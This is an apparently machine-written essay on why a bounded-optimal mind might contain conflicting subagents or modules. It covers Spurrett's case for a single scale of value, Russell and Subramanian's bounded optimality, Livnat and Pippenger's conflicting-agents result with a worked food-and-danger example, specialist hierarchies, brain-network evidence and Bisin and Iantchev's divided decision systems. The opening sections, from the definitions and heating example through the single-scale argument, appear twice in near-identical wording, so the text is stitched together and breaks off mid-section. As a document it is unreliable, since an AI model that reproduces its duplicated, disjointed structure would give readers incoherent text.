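# Why a well-designed mind might contain conflicting agents or modules

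## What internal conflict is, and why it looks like a design fault

Internal conflict occurs when parts of one system favour incompatible actions. *The modular mind and psychiatry* traces this view of the human mind from Plato, who pictured reason as a charioteer with one disciplined horse and one unruly one, through Freud's ego, superego and id, to therapists who help a patient reconcile a wish to live with a wish to die. Most such accounts treat the conflict as an affliction. Several arguments from biology, economics and computer science suggest that even a mind built as well as its limits of size, information or learning allow might contain it. Yet conflict strongly seems like a design fault, and a heating problem shows why.

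Suppose a room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the outside air, which is at 11°C. An electric heater set to 23°C supplies 1,000 watts for each degree the room is below that setting, and an air conditioner set to 20°C removes 1,000 watts for each degree the room is above its setting. The room settles at 21°C, so neither device reaches its setting. The heater supplies 2,000 watts, the air conditioner removes 1,000, and the other 1,000 leak through the walls. If the air conditioner uses one watt of electricity for every three watts of heat it moves, the two devices together draw about 2,330 watts. A single controller could hold the room at 21°C with the heater alone, using 1,000 watts, so running both devices uses about 32 extra kilowatt-hours a day.

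If the settings are swapped, so that the heater is set to 20°C and the air conditioner to 23°C, the air conditioner never switches on and the waste disappears. The problem was that the two controllers had targets no room can meet at once, not that there were two of them.

An agent is a system, or part of one, whose behaviour is well described as pursuing a goal. The heater with its thermostat is an agent in a minimal sense. A subagent is an agent that forms part of a larger one. A module is a specialised part that works largely on its own and shares limited information with the rest. It need not have a goal, so a thermometer wired to both devices would be a module. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. In a unitary system, one connected process with one measure of value decides every action. Arbitration is the procedure that turns conflicting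 proposals from different parts into one action. The only arbitration in the room happens in the air, where the two flows add together.

### Facts, goals and the use of the body

Parts of a system can represent the same facts differently. The neuroscientist David Eagleman gives memory as an example in Edge's *Ceaseless Reinvention Leads To Overlapping Solutions*, a short essay on the brain as "a machine built of conflicting parts". The hippocampus normally consolidates the memory of an event, but in a robbery or a car accident the amygdala also lays down a second record that is hard to erase and prone to return in flashes. The two records can compete to shape what the person remembers, even though no part of the person wants anything different.

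Conflict over goals is like a heater and an air conditioner working against each other. A common human example is a broken resolution. Gordon Foxall (2016), in *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems*, describes reading the television listings at breakfast, vowing to watch none of the programs, and watching them that evening.

Parts of a mind can also agree on every fact and every goal and still conflict because they need the same muscles. A thirsty, hungry animal needs both the pool and the pasture, but it can walk to only one at a time. The philosopher David Spurrett's *The Descent of Preferences* (2018) draws on the physiologist Charles Sherrington's idea of the "final common path", a channel where competing reflexes converge and a single reflex, rather than a blend, gains control of the muscles. An eye cannot turn up and down at once, and an arm that tried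 to flex and extend at full strength could injure itself.

Any of these conflicts can be between rivals with different aims or between rivals that share an aim but pursue it differently. *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*, an earlier paper by Spurrett, uses habit and planning as an example of shared aims. Planning is slower than habit and uses more resources. Each makes its own sort of error, so they sometimes favour different actions, but neither has interests of its own. The organism has to work out when planning would correct enough of habit's mistakes to justify the extra resources. The skin's separate receptors for warmth and cold are an even clearer case. They push behaviour in opposite directions, but it would be a mistake to think that one of them aims to overheat the body.

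Rivals over method would come to agree if they had the same complete information and unlimited time, but rivals over goals would still disagree. Eagleman's essay on Edge doesn't distinguish the two. Its first cases are infidelity and cheating on diets, where parts of a person want different things, but it describes the two halves of the brain as "agents with the same goals but slightly different ways of going about it". A second goal is much harder to justify than a second method, which almost everyone accepts can be useful.

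### The case for a single scale of value

The argument for unity starts from an animal's many needs, such as water, food, salt, rest, mates and safety. Meeting them takes time and energy and exposes the animal to predators. The same limbs serve all these needs, so taking one action means giving up whatever the best alternative would have brought. Spurrett argues that preferences evolved to handle this problem. By preferences he means internal states, not necessarily conscious, that represent the expected value of the available actions. An animal with preferences can choose the better action more often than one without them, and so gets more of what it needs from the same body.

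The only common unit for comparing every option is something abstract, like utility. Calories don't work, because the scarcest resource is sometimes energy, sometimes water and sometimes time. (Shoppers who are not poor, he notes, are more likely to run short of time than of money.)

With twenty possible actions, a system that scores each one on a single scale needs twenty numbers and nineteen comparisons to find the largest. A system that stores a separate verdict for every pair needs 190 verdicts, and a twenty-first action adds twenty more. Scores also keep choices consistent, whereas separate verdicts can form a cycle in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. An agent with such a cycle is open to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to it, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences.

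A simpler alternative is to rank the drives once and let the higher always override the lower, as some animals do. One sea slug eats almost anything, but while it lays eggs it releases a hormone that shuts down feeding, so it avoids eating them without having to weigh the value of an egg. Spurrett grants that such arrangements work, but points out that a fixed ranking misses opportunities. If any amount of water outranks any amount of food, the animal will pass up a large meal for one sip.

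There is evidence that brains use something like a common scale. In experiments that Spurrett reviews, rats traded electrical stimulation of the brain against sugar solution, and chose sensibly when one option combined the two. When monkeys chose between targets by moving their eyes, activity in the circuits that produce those movements rose and fell with the amount of juice they could expect from each target. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover, who ran the rat experiments, concluded that orderly choice requires a single scale. Spurrett defends the weaker claim that a single scale is one workable way to produce orderly choice, which seems to be all the evidence supports.

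He also admits that no known organism has the complete and consistent preferences that the unqualified argument implies it should have. Representing value takes energy, time and nerve tissue. Animals therefore compress the signals, group options together, decide urgent matters by reflex and spread valuation across many brain regions, which can then conflict. Natural selection favours preferences only where their benefits outweigh the resources they use, and the same applies to each further increase in unity.

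### The best possible agent and the best that can be built

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian distinguish what an agent does from the program that produces that behavior.

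## What internal conflict is, and why it looks like a design fault

A system is in internal conflict when its parts favour incompatible actions. *The modular mind and psychiatry* traces this view of the human mind from Plato, who pictured reason as a charioteer with one disciplined horse and one unruly one, through Freud's ego, superego and id, to therapists who help a patient reconcile a wish to live with a wish to die. Most such accounts treat the conflict as an affliction. But several arguments from biology, economics and computer science suggest that even a mind built as well as its limits of size, information or learning allow might contain it. Conflict still looks very much like a design fault, and a heating problem shows why.

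Suppose a room loses 100 watts of heat for each degree it is warmer than the outside air, which is at 11°C. A heater set to 23°C supplies 1,000 watts for each degree the room is below that, and an air conditioner set to 20°C removes 1,000 watts for each degree the room is above that. The room settles at 21°C, so neither device reaches its setting. The heater supplies 2,000 watts, the air conditioner removes 1,000, and the other 1,000 leak through the walls. A single controller could hold the room at 21°C by supplying 1,000 watts. If the heater is electric and the air conditioner uses one watt of electricity for every three watts of heat it moves, the pair draws about 2,330 watts and uses 32 kilowatt-hours a day more than the single controller.

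If we swap the settings, so that the heater aims at 20°C and the air conditioner at 23°C, the air conditioner never switches on and the waste disappears. The waste came from the incompatible targets, not from having two controllers.

An agent is a system, or part of one, whose behaviour is well described as pursuing a goal. The heater with its thermostat is an agent in a minimal sense. A subagent is an agent that forms part of a larger one. A module is a specialised part that works largely on its own and shares limited information with the rest. It need not have a goal, so a thermometer wired to both devices would be a module. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. In a unitary system, one connected process with one measure of value determines every action. Arbitration is the procedure that turns conflicting proposals from different parts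 into one action. In the room, the only arbitration is the two flows adding together in the air.

### Facts, goals and the use of the body

Parts of a system can disagree about what is true. The neuroscientist David Eagleman gives memory as an example in Edge's *Ceaseless Reinvention Leads To Overlapping Solutions*, an essay on the brain as "a machine built of conflicting parts". The hippocampus normally consolidates the memory of an event, but in a robbery or a car accident the amygdala lays down a second record, which is hard to erase and liable to return in flashes. The two records can differ without any conflict between the person's goals.

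In a conflict over goals, parts of the mind work against each other, like a heater and an air conditioner running in the same room. An everyday example is people breaking their resolutions. Gordon Foxall's *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems* (2016) describes reading the television listings at breakfast, vowing to watch none of the programmes, and watching them that evening.

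Parts of a mind can agree on every fact and every goal and still conflict because they need the same muscles. A thirsty, hungry animal needs both the pool and the pasture, but it can walk to only one at a time. *The Descent of Preferences*, by the philosopher David Spurrett (2018), takes up the physiologist Charles Sherrington's idea of a "final common path", in which competing reflexes converge on one channel to the muscles and a single reflex, rather than a blend, gains control of them. An eye cannot turn up and down at once, and an arm that tried to bend and straighten at full strength could injure itself.

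A separate distinction is whether conflicting systems have different aims or pursue the same aim in different ways. *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*, an earlier paper by Spurrett, uses habit and planning as an example of shared aims. Habit is quick and takes little effort, while planning is slow and takes more. They make different kinds of error, so they sometimes favour different actions, but neither has an interest of its own. The organism has to work out when planning would correct enough of habit's mistakes to justify the extra time and effort. The skin's separate receptors for warmth and cold are a clearer example. They push behaviour in opposite directions, but it would be a mistake to think that one of them wants the body to overheat.

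Given the same complete information and unlimited time, rivals over method would come to agree, but rivals over goals would still disagree. Eagleman's essay on Edge does not separate the two kinds. Its first cases are infidelity and cheating on diets, where parts of a person want different things, but it describes the two halves of the brain as "agents with the same goals but slightly different ways of going about it". A second goal is much harder to justify than a second method, which almost everyone accepts can be useful.

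### The case for a single scale of value

The argument for unity starts from an animal's many needs, such as water, food, salt, rest, mates and safety. Meeting them takes energy and time and exposes the animal to predators. It uses the same limbs for all of them, so doing one thing means giving up whatever the best alternative would have brought. Spurrett argues that preferences evolved to handle this problem. He defines them as internal states, not necessarily conscious, that represent the expected value of the available actions. An animal with preferences can pick the better action more often, and so gets more of what it needs from the same body.

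The common scale for comparing options has to be abstract, something like utility. Calories won't work because the scarcest resource keeps changing. Sometimes it is energy, sometimes water, and sometimes time. He notes that shoppers who are not poor are more likely to run short of time than of money.

Scoring every action on a single scale takes less storage than keeping a separate verdict for each pair. With twenty possible actions, a system that scores each one needs twenty numbers and nineteen comparisons to find the highest. A system that stores a verdict for every pair needs 190 verdicts, and a twenty-first action adds twenty more. Scores also keep choices consistent, because numbers have a fixed order, whereas separate verdicts can form a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. An agent with such a cycle is open to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to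 it, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences.

A simpler alternative is to rank the drives once and let the higher always override the lower. Some animals do this. Sea slugs that eat almost anything would eat their own eggs, but while laying they release a hormone that shuts down feeding, so they don't need to weigh the value of an egg. Spurrett grants that such arrangements work, but he points out that fixed rankings miss potential gains. If any amount of water outranks any amount of food, the animal passes up a large meal for one sip.

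Some experiments suggest that brains use something like a common scale. In experiments that Spurrett reviews, rats traded electrical stimulation of the brain against sugar solution, and took account of what they were giving up even when one option combined the two. When monkeys chose between targets by moving their eyes, activity in the circuits that produce those movements varied with the juice they could expect from each target. Shizgal and Conover, who ran the rat experiments, concluded that orderly choice requires a single scale. Spurrett defends the weaker claim that a single scale is one workable way to produce orderly choice, and the evidence seems to support no more than that.

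He also admits that no organism has the complete and consistent preferences that would be best according to the unqualified argument. Representing value takes a lot of resources, so animals compress the signals, group options together, decide some urgent matters by reflex and spread valuation across many brain regions, which can then assign conflicting values. Natural selection favours preferences only where their benefits outweigh the resources they use, and the same presumably applies to each increase in unity.

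### The best possible agent and the best buildable one

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give this point a precise form. They separate what an agent does from the program that makes it do it. Write $V(f, E)$ for the average utility that a pattern of behaviour $f$ earns across a set of environments $E$. A perfectly rational agent has the best pattern of all:

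$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_f V(f, E)$$

In any interesting environment no machine can behave this way, because working out the best action takes time and the world does not wait. A chess program that searches every line to the end will find the right move, but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Russell and Subramanian therefore search over programs $l$ in the set $L_M$ that a given machine $M$ can run:

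$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E)$$

An agent running that program is bounded-optimal. More loosely, a bounded-optimal system is the best one that anyone can build within given limits on size, time or information.

The two standards can call for different structures. Suppose a machine has a quick procedure that takes one second and gives an answer worth 0.4, and a slow one that takes five seconds and gives an answer worth 0.9. If the deadline falls at exactly five seconds, the best program runs only the slow procedure, because running the quick one first would leave too little time for it. Now suppose the deadline falls at random between zero and ten seconds, and a signal tells the machine to act on the best answer it has so far. The slow procedure alone finishes in time half the time, so it is worth 0.45 on average. The quick one alone is worth 0.36. Running the quick one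 and then the slow one is worth 0.56, because the machine has only the quick answer 50% of the time and has both answers 40% of the time. An agent that thought instantly would have no use for the quick procedure, but the best agent on this machine under the random deadline contains both, and they may well recommend different actions.

Russell and Subramanian proved the general result for known and uncertain deadlines and tested it on a simulated mail sorter, which has to read the postal code on each letter before the next arrives. The best sequence of recognition networks beat the best single network by about 7 per cent at the arrival rate that suited both, with no extra computing power, and its advantage grew as arrival times became less regular. The size of the gain depends on the curve they assumed for how accuracy improves with time. The networks all serve the same goal, putting letters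 in the right bin, so the result covers competing methods but not competing goals.

In their framework, the utility function belongs to the designer's problem, and the best program need not contain it. The definition therefore allows a program whose parts pursue other goals, including rival ones, provided that no other program the machine can run scores higher on the designer's measure. Whether such cases exist depends on the particular machine and its limits.

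### Conflict that no designer would want

Humans might be conflicted for reasons unrelated to good design, such as a clash of interests among the genes in a single body. Spurrett gives an example from the biologist David Haig. Bob has a half-sister, Maddy, who shares only his mother. A gene Bob inherited from his mother has a one in two chance of being in Maddy, so it gains when Bob helps her if her benefit is more than twice his loss. A gene from his father is not in Maddy, so it never gains from his help. If Bob loses 1 by helping and Maddy gains 3, the two halves of his genome have opposite interests.

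Genes can act on such differences because chemical marks added in the egg and sperm make some genes more or less active depending on which parent they came from. In mice, the father's copy of one gene produces a growth factor, and the mother's copy of another produces a molecule that breaks the growth factor down. The two effects largely cancel, which wastes some of the body's resources.

Spurrett argues that conflict between genes over how to build a system need not leave conflict inside the system. Suppose paternal genes favour more crying in infants and maternal genes less. Each baby still ends up with one definite tendency to cry, which differs from what the genome as a whole would favour but is not in conflict with itself. He therefore thinks it skips a step to conclude that the mind is divided, as the biologist Robert Trivers does when he writes that people "literally have a paternal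 self and a maternal self". Spurrett does allow that rival genes might enlarge or shrink existing brain systems, and so shift the balance between them.

The other candidate is leftover design. Evolution modifies what is already there, and a clumsy arrangement can survive because no small change improves it. The economist Jeffrey Ely has modelled this process. Spurrett suggests the separate warmth and cold receptors may be a relic of this kind, having evolved one at a time.

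On both accounts, an unconstrained redesign could remove the conflict and leave the organism no worse off. Anyone arguing that conflict is good design has to show that removing it under the same limits would leave the organism worse off.

### One person or several agents

Foxall raises a more basic objection. The man who swears off television at breakfast and watches it at night is, he says, "one person or agent with conflicting interests", whose preferences have changed with his circumstances. Foxall adds that without a single person who persists through the day there would be nothing to explain, since two separate selves need not be consistent with each other. He accepts that the brain has rival impulsive and executive systems, but he places the agent in a third, reflective level that decides between them.

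A standard formula for how people discount delayed rewards supports him. It values a reward of size A after a delay of D days at A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 and a person must choose between a reward of 50 and a reward of 100 that comes three days later. Ten days before the smaller reward is due, it is worth about 4.5 and the larger about 7.1. On the day itself, the smaller is worth 50 and the larger 25. The person's preference reverses even though the same formula applies throughout.

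*Collaborative Irrationality, Akrasia, and Groupthink* reports a widespread view that we can explain without paradox how people act against their own judgement only if an individual has several rational centres. The paper also notes a difficulty with this view, since a conflict between two agents is no more an inconsistency than a quarrel between neighbours is.

Part of Foxall's case rests on defining a person's utility function by what the person does. Because a person can do only one thing at a time, he argues, they have only one utility function at a time. By that standard, the room also has only one. Between 20°C and 23°C, the heater and air conditioner together affect its temperature exactly as a single controller would if it aimed at 21.5°C and supplied 2,000 watts per degree of shortfall, so an observer with only a thermometer could not tell the difference.

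Spurrett offers a better test, which counts parts as conflicting agents when they have incompatible preferences about what the whole system does and some means of acting on them. The warmth and cold receptors fail the first condition, and habit and planning usually do too. The heater and the air conditioner meet both. To be useful, the label should also predict something that a single goal would not. Treating the heater and the air conditioner as conflicting agents predicts the electricity bill. It also predicts that if someone unplugs the air conditioner, the room will warm to nearly 22°C, which we could not have predicted from the room's old behaviour or from its supposed target of 21.5°C.

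## Livnat and Pippenger: the best small brain can be made of selfish parts

Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, analysed decision-making structures mathematically. They found that, under natural physiological limitations, the best structure can contain conflicting "selfish" agents even though the whole system has a single purpose. Natural selection could therefore produce a conflicted mind while acting only on whole animals, without any conflict between the genes within an animal.

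Livnat and Pippenger start from a puzzle: many people explain behaviour by internal conflict, but conflict looks maladaptive next to a seamless decision process, so evolution should have removed it. That argument is sound if size is unlimited, because a seamless process could then copy whatever a divided system does and improve on it. By the standard of bounded optimality, the argument fails if the seamless process is too big to build.

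A system with one purpose can have parts with other purposes because a small part may not have the information to pursue the system's goal, even if a designer could presumably assign it that goal. Such a part can only pursue a substitute, and two substitutes for the same goal can conflict.

### Two senses with one bit each

An invented example, not Livnat and Pippenger's, shows how this can happen. An animal comes across patches of ground that contain food *f* and danger *d*. Both *f* and *d* can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and all 16 combinations are equally likely. The animal gains *f* − *d* by approaching a patch and 0 by staying away. One part of the animal detects only food and another detects only danger. Each part sends a one-bit signal to a simple circuit that turns the two signals into an action.

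An animal that knew both numbers would approach whenever there was more food than danger, and would earn 10 over the 16 patches. The best one-bit animal earns 9. One such animal has a food part that signals "go" when *f* is at least 1, a danger part that signals "go" when *d* is at most 1, and a circuit that makes the animal approach only if both signals are "go". The table shows the payoff of approaching each patch, with the patches this animal approaches in bold.

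| | *d* = 0 | *d* = 1 | *d* = 2 | *d* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 3 | **3** | **2** | 1 | 0 |
| *f* = 2 | **2** | **1** | 0 | −1 |
| *f* = 1 | **1** | **0** | −1 | −2 |
| *f* = 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

No one-bit animal can earn 10. With only two signals, the food part has to send the same signal for some levels of food. To earn 10, it can't group 0 with 2, because at a danger of 1 the animal should avoid a patch with 0 food and approach one with 2. For similar reasons it can't group 1 with 3 or 0 with 3. That leaves only one split, with 0 and 1 together and 2 and 3 together, and the same reasoning applies to the danger part. But then the animal has to treat a patch with one unit of food and no danger, where approaching earns 1, like a patch with no food and one unit of danger, where approaching loses 1. So it must make at least one mistake, and since all the payoffs are whole numbers,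 it can't earn more than 9.

The two parts conflict at the six patches that have some food and a danger of 2 or 3. There the food part signals "go" and the danger part blocks the approach. Blocking saves the animal a total of 4 units at three of these patches and makes no difference at two. At the sixth, where *f* is 3 and *d* is 2, blocking loses the animal a gain of 1.

Taking away the danger part's power to block would prevent that mistake, but the animal would then approach every patch with any food in it and earn 6. With the food part alone and a stricter rule, approaching only when *f* was at least 2, it would earn 8. With the danger part alone, it would also earn at most 8. Under the same limits, every animal with a single part therefore does worse than the best animal with two parts that sometimes oppose each other.

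### Rival goals or missing information

The example can be described in terms of selfish parts. Suppose the food part values an approach at *f* − 0.5, the danger part values it at 1.5 − *d*, and each values staying away at 0. Each part then does best for itself by signalling as described above. At the patch where *f* is 3 and *d* is 2, the food part would gain 2.5 from an approach, the danger part would lose 0.5, and the whole animal would gain 1. In this interpretation, the danger part blocks the approach because it cares only about danger.

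But the same signals also fit parts that share the animal's goal and lack information. The food part's signal matters only when the danger part signals "go", so the danger is then 0 or 1, or 0.5 on average. Approaching then gains the animal 0.5 on average with one unit of food and loses it 0.5 with none, so an unselfish food part would signal "go" when *f* is at least 1. The danger part's signal matters only when there is some food, and the average amount is then 2. An unselfish danger part would therefore signal "go" at a danger of 0 or 1 and "stop" at 3. At 2, "stop" does as well as "go".

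Someone who watched the animal at all 16 patches couldn't tell whether its danger part was selfish. They could tell if the danger part were able to detect food as well. An unselfish danger part would then stop blocking the approach at the patch with three units of food and two of danger, and the animal would earn the full 10, while a selfish one would keep blocking it and the animal would still earn 9.

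In the example as it stands, the danger part is only a switch that trips at 2, and it doesn't represent any goal. Describing it as an agent predicts its behaviour, but describing it as a switch predicts the same behaviour and assumes less. Researchers often use the language of agents in this loose way. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* treats brain regions as players in a game, each trying to maximise its influence over the others, and notes that game theory works well in fields where the players lack agency, such as the study of how animals forage. Calling a region a player helps researchers calculate what it should do, but doesn't imply that it wants anything.

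Selfish parts can't improve on the best unselfish design under the same limits, because the best design is by definition the one that earns the most for the whole. They can at most be a way of building that design. This might help if a part with a narrow goal is smaller or simpler than a part with the goal of the whole. Another possible reason for rivalry is private information, which Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2013) study in a model of brain systems that compete for resources.

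### When the limit eases

In the example, relaxing the limit very slightly is enough. Suppose the food part can send one of three signals, for no food, some food (1 or 2) or plenty (3), while the danger part still sends a single bit. The circuit now approaches if there is plenty of food, or if there is some food and the danger is low. This animal earns 10.

The two parts still sometimes send signals that favour different actions. When *f* is 3 and *d* is 2, for example, the food part signals plenty and the danger part signals high danger. But with better arbitration, the circuit can now distinguish when the food is worth the risk, so the disagreement no longer makes its choices worse.

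With the third signal, the animal gains one extra unit over 16 patches, or about 0.06 per patch, a tenth of what the perfect animal gains. If the extra nerve tissue uses up more than that, the best animal will keep the one-bit food part and keep making the mistake.

The senses could also be joined. A part that detected both food and danger could settle the question by itself and send the answer in a single bit. So the trouble comes both from the number of bits and from the fact that neither part detects what the other detects. Joining the senses takes wiring, and whether that uses fewer resources than a third signal depends on the animal.

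Suppose instead that food and danger can each take any value between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The perfect animal earns 1/6 per patch on average. The best animal with one bit from each part earns 4/27, which is eight-ninths as much. It approaches when the food is above 1/3 and the danger is below 2/3, or uses an equally good rule that mirrors this one. It does the wrong thing at one patch in six, but only where the food and the danger differ by less than a third, so each mistake loses little. Extra signals would narrow the gap, but no finite number would close it.

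Conflict may persist in a real animal even after its limits ease. If the parts share goals, giving them more information is enough to end the conflict. If they have narrow goals of their own, those goals also have to change. Evolution might eventually change them, but until then the animal would have parts suited to a smaller brain.

### Possible and common

Livnat and Pippenger claim that an optimal system *can* involve conflicting agents. This is enough to refute the view that natural selection must always remove conflict, as they set out to do. It doesn't tell us how often conflict is optimal. For that, we would need to know what share of the decisions real animals face have the structure that makes conflict optimal.

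Even in the food and danger example, the best animal has two parts that sometimes disagree, but their disagreement doesn't have to stop it from getting something good. Six patterns of behaviour score 9. In one of them, the animal approaches when *f* is at least 1 and *d* is at most 2. Its danger part blocks an approach only when the danger is 3, and there is never enough food for that to be a mistake. The animal's only mistake is approaching the patch with one unit of food and two of danger, where both parts signal "go" and it loses 1.

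Conflict is also not useful by itself. Each part in the example can signal "go" or "stop" at each of four levels, so it has 16 possible rules. An animal that approaches only when both parts signal "go" therefore has 256 possible pairs of rules. Three of those pairs earn 9, but the average over all 256 is 0, the same as never approaching anything. An animal whose parts had arbitrary goals would do badly, because the parts' rules rarely fit each other well enough to make a good design.

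*Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* describes a similar pattern in larger systems. When simple utility-maximising agents constrain one another in a network, their conflicting interests generally prevent them from finding the arrangement with the highest total utility. This is normally expected of selfish parts that have not been selected to work together. Livnat and Pippenger's result is compatible with this finding because it concerns systems whose parts were selected for the good of the whole.

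The MaRDI portal's *Adi Livnat* page lists a later paper of his on a related point, titled "Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems". "Likely" is stronger than "can", but it applies to mistakes, and a system can make systematic mistakes without any conflict between its parts. The one-bit animal always makes the mistake of approaching a patch with one unit of food and two of danger, and its parts agree.

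### Specialists that share a goal

Other work on limited parts arrives at a division of labour without any selfishness. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, compared ways of combining units that can each process only a certain amount of information. Before a unit learns anything about the state of the world *w*, it has a default probability *q*(*a*) of taking each action *a*. Learning about *w* allows it to move away from its defaults, and how far it moves, on average, measures how much information it has processed. The best a unit can do within its limit is to choose action *a* with probability

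$$P(a \mid w) = \frac{q(a)\, e^{\beta U(a,w)}}{Z(w)}$$

where *U* is the utility of the action in that state and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number *β* is larger for units with more capacity. At zero, the unit ignores the world and follows its defaults, and as *β* grows the unit approaches perfect rationality. For example, if a unit is equally inclined by default towards two actions worth 1 and 0, it picks the better one 73 per cent of the time when *β* is 1 and 95 per cent of the time when *β* is 3.

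To see why specialists help, suppose there are eight equally likely situations and each calls for a different action. A unit that starts with no preference among the actions must process three bits of information to always pick the right one. If it can process only two bits, it can be right at most about 86 per cent of the time. Now suppose a coordinating unit uses one bit to choose between two specialists, each of which handles four of the actions. The chosen specialist needs two bits to find the right action, so no unit exceeds its limit and the system is always right. The system has more total capacity because it has more units, but it could not have used the extra capacity without dividing up the work.

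Gottwald and Braun found that systems with specialists at the bottom and coordinators above them generally outperform other structures across a wide range of objectives and resource limits. All their units serve one utility function. Each unit maximises the utility of the whole system minus a penalty for the information processing that later units will have to do, so it takes account of the work it creates for the others, which a selfish unit would not do.

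The comparison doesn't count against Livnat and Pippenger, because Gottwald and Braun assumed a shared utility from the start. Selfish units with the same limits could match the best system but not beat it, because the optimisation already considers any behaviour they could produce. Gottwald and Braun's work does suggest that limits on parts are a reason to expect specialisation, but that we need a further reason to expect specialists with their own goals.

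### Whether real brains fit

Inconsistent choices are weak evidence that a brain contains conflicting parts, even when they are the best a limited brain can do. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, argues that people and animals choose inconsistently because representing values more precisely would use more energy than it is worth. Benon and Daunizeau (2025) similarly suggest that evolution produced computations in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that handles information about value, that are "rational enough" given the energy neurons use. Both accounts describe imprecision, which a single decision process can have without any conflicting parts. Someone who picks the apple on Monday and the orange on Tuesday may just have a noisy sense of how much they like each one.

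It's also unclear how far the brain divides into separate parts. How Emotions Are Made's *Evolution favors non-modular solutions* claims that biological systems do not normally evolve separate units with independent functions, and that evolution will favour a general-purpose network when it works well enough with few enough resources. Even where the parts are physically separate, they may not do different things. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2021) found that dividing a small, precisely controlled artificial neural network into modules did not in general make the modules specialise. They specialised only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable. Food and danger in the invented example are separable in this way, because each adds to or subtracts from the payoff regardless of the other. Many things a brain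 has to judge, such as whether a face is friendly, are probably harder to split up.

The most direct recent evidence on competition inside brains comes from an Oxford-led study by Luppi, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2026), *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation*. They built computer models of the brains of 100 people, 19 macaques and 10 mice. The models treat each brain region as an oscillator, tuned to just below the point where it would oscillate on its own. Maps of the nerve tracts in each species determine which regions are linked. An algorithm then adjusts the strength of these links, without adding new ones, until the pattern of which regions' activity rises and falls together resembles the pattern in the animal's brain scans.

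Most earlier models of this kind assumed that links are cooperative, so that more activity in region A means more activity in region B. Luppi and colleagues compared a model with only cooperative links to one whose links could also be competitive, meaning that more activity in A reduces activity in B. The algorithm could have left every link cooperative, but it made some competitive in every individual. Competitive links made up 25 per cent of the total in humans, 38 per cent in macaques and 28 per cent in mice. The cooperative links mostly formed clusters, and the competitive ones ran long distances between them.

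The models with competitive links matched the scans much better. At group level, the correlation between simulated and real patterns rose from 0.42 to 0.87 in one species, from 0.65 to 0.87 in another and from 0.74 to 0.95 in the third. Some improvement is to be expected, since a model that allows competitive links can still do everything it could do without them. But the models also became more realistic in ways the algorithm did not optimize for, such as how the brain alternates between periods when its regions work together and periods when they work apart, which is a better reason to take the result seriously. The competitive models also performed better in tests of neuromorphic computing, which uses brain-like networks to compute.

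In the University of Oxford's account of the study, Luppi connects it with the everyday experience of focusing attention, where brain systems have to compete for limited resources. That may be right, but in the models a competitive link is only one where activity in one region lowers activity in another. The paper warns that such links need not be inhibition in the usual sense, where one neuron suppresses another. They could come from delays in signals between regions, or from the way blood flow affects the scans.

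One brain region can suppress another while both serve the same goal, so suppression alone does not show that they are in conflict. When you bend your arm, the nerve circuits that contract the biceps also relax the triceps, which makes the arm easier to bend.

Conflict over goals can occur where every link is cooperative. When the heater and the air conditioner have incompatible settings, the heater warms the room, which makes the air conditioner work harder, and the air conditioner cools the room, which makes the heater work harder. Each raises the other's activity, so both links are cooperative by the definition that Luppi and colleagues use, even though the machines work against each other. A switch that turned off one machine whenever the other was running would make the link competitive and stop the waste.

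Competitive links are therefore weak evidence about whether brain regions want different things, and so is a person having competing goals. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond yes or no* reports on a study in *Nature* of how the human brain continuously balances competing goals, such as finishing a project and answering a text. A brain could do that by weighing both goals on a single scale, without different regions favoring different goals.

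To find evidence of rival goals, researchers would need a test like the one for the danger part. They would have to identify a region that pushes the animal towards some outcome, give that region the information that the outcome is bad for the animal overall, and see whether it keeps pushing. Brain scans that record which regions are active together can't provide this evidence, because they don't show how a region would respond to new information.

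## Bisin and Iantchev: divided and unified decision systems under mutation

In Livnat and Pippenger's analysis, conflict is useful because the decision system has to be small. Another limit is that parents pass on their design with errors, so a good design has to keep working after mutations damage parts of it. In *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (2010), the economists Bisin and Iantchev compare a unified and a divided decision system under this limit. They argue that the divided system does better in the long run, and that conflict inside it is useful in a changing world. Their mathematics supports the first claim much better than the second. The paper exists as two drafts from May and June 2010, and no journal seems to have published it, so its proofs and figures may never have been peer reviewed.

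### Two advisers and a supervisor

Both systems have three modules. In the unitary design, all three connect directly to each other and together produce one action. In the divided design, two of the modules are advisers with no direct link between them. Each recommends an action, and the third module, a supervisor, carries out one of the two recommendations. The supervisor has a preferred action of its own but can't carry it out. It chooses whichever recommendation is closer to it:

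$$a = \arg\min_{x \in \{a_1, a_2\}} w(x, a_3)$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the advisers' recommendations, $a_3$ is the supervisor's preferred action, and $w$ measures the distance between two actions.

Suppose someone has 100 to spend over two months, and their supervisor would ideally spend 50 in the first. If one adviser recommends spending 80 and the other 40, the supervisor chooses 40 because it is closer to 50. Bisin and Iantchev interpret the two advisers as two levels of self-control, which connects their design to a 1981 model by Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin, in which a far-sighted planner restrains a doer who cares only about the present. The match is only approximate, because the closer recommendation isn't always the better one. With recommendations of 59 and 40, the supervisor would choose 59, even if overspending by 9 did more harm than underspending by 10.

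### Which mutations count

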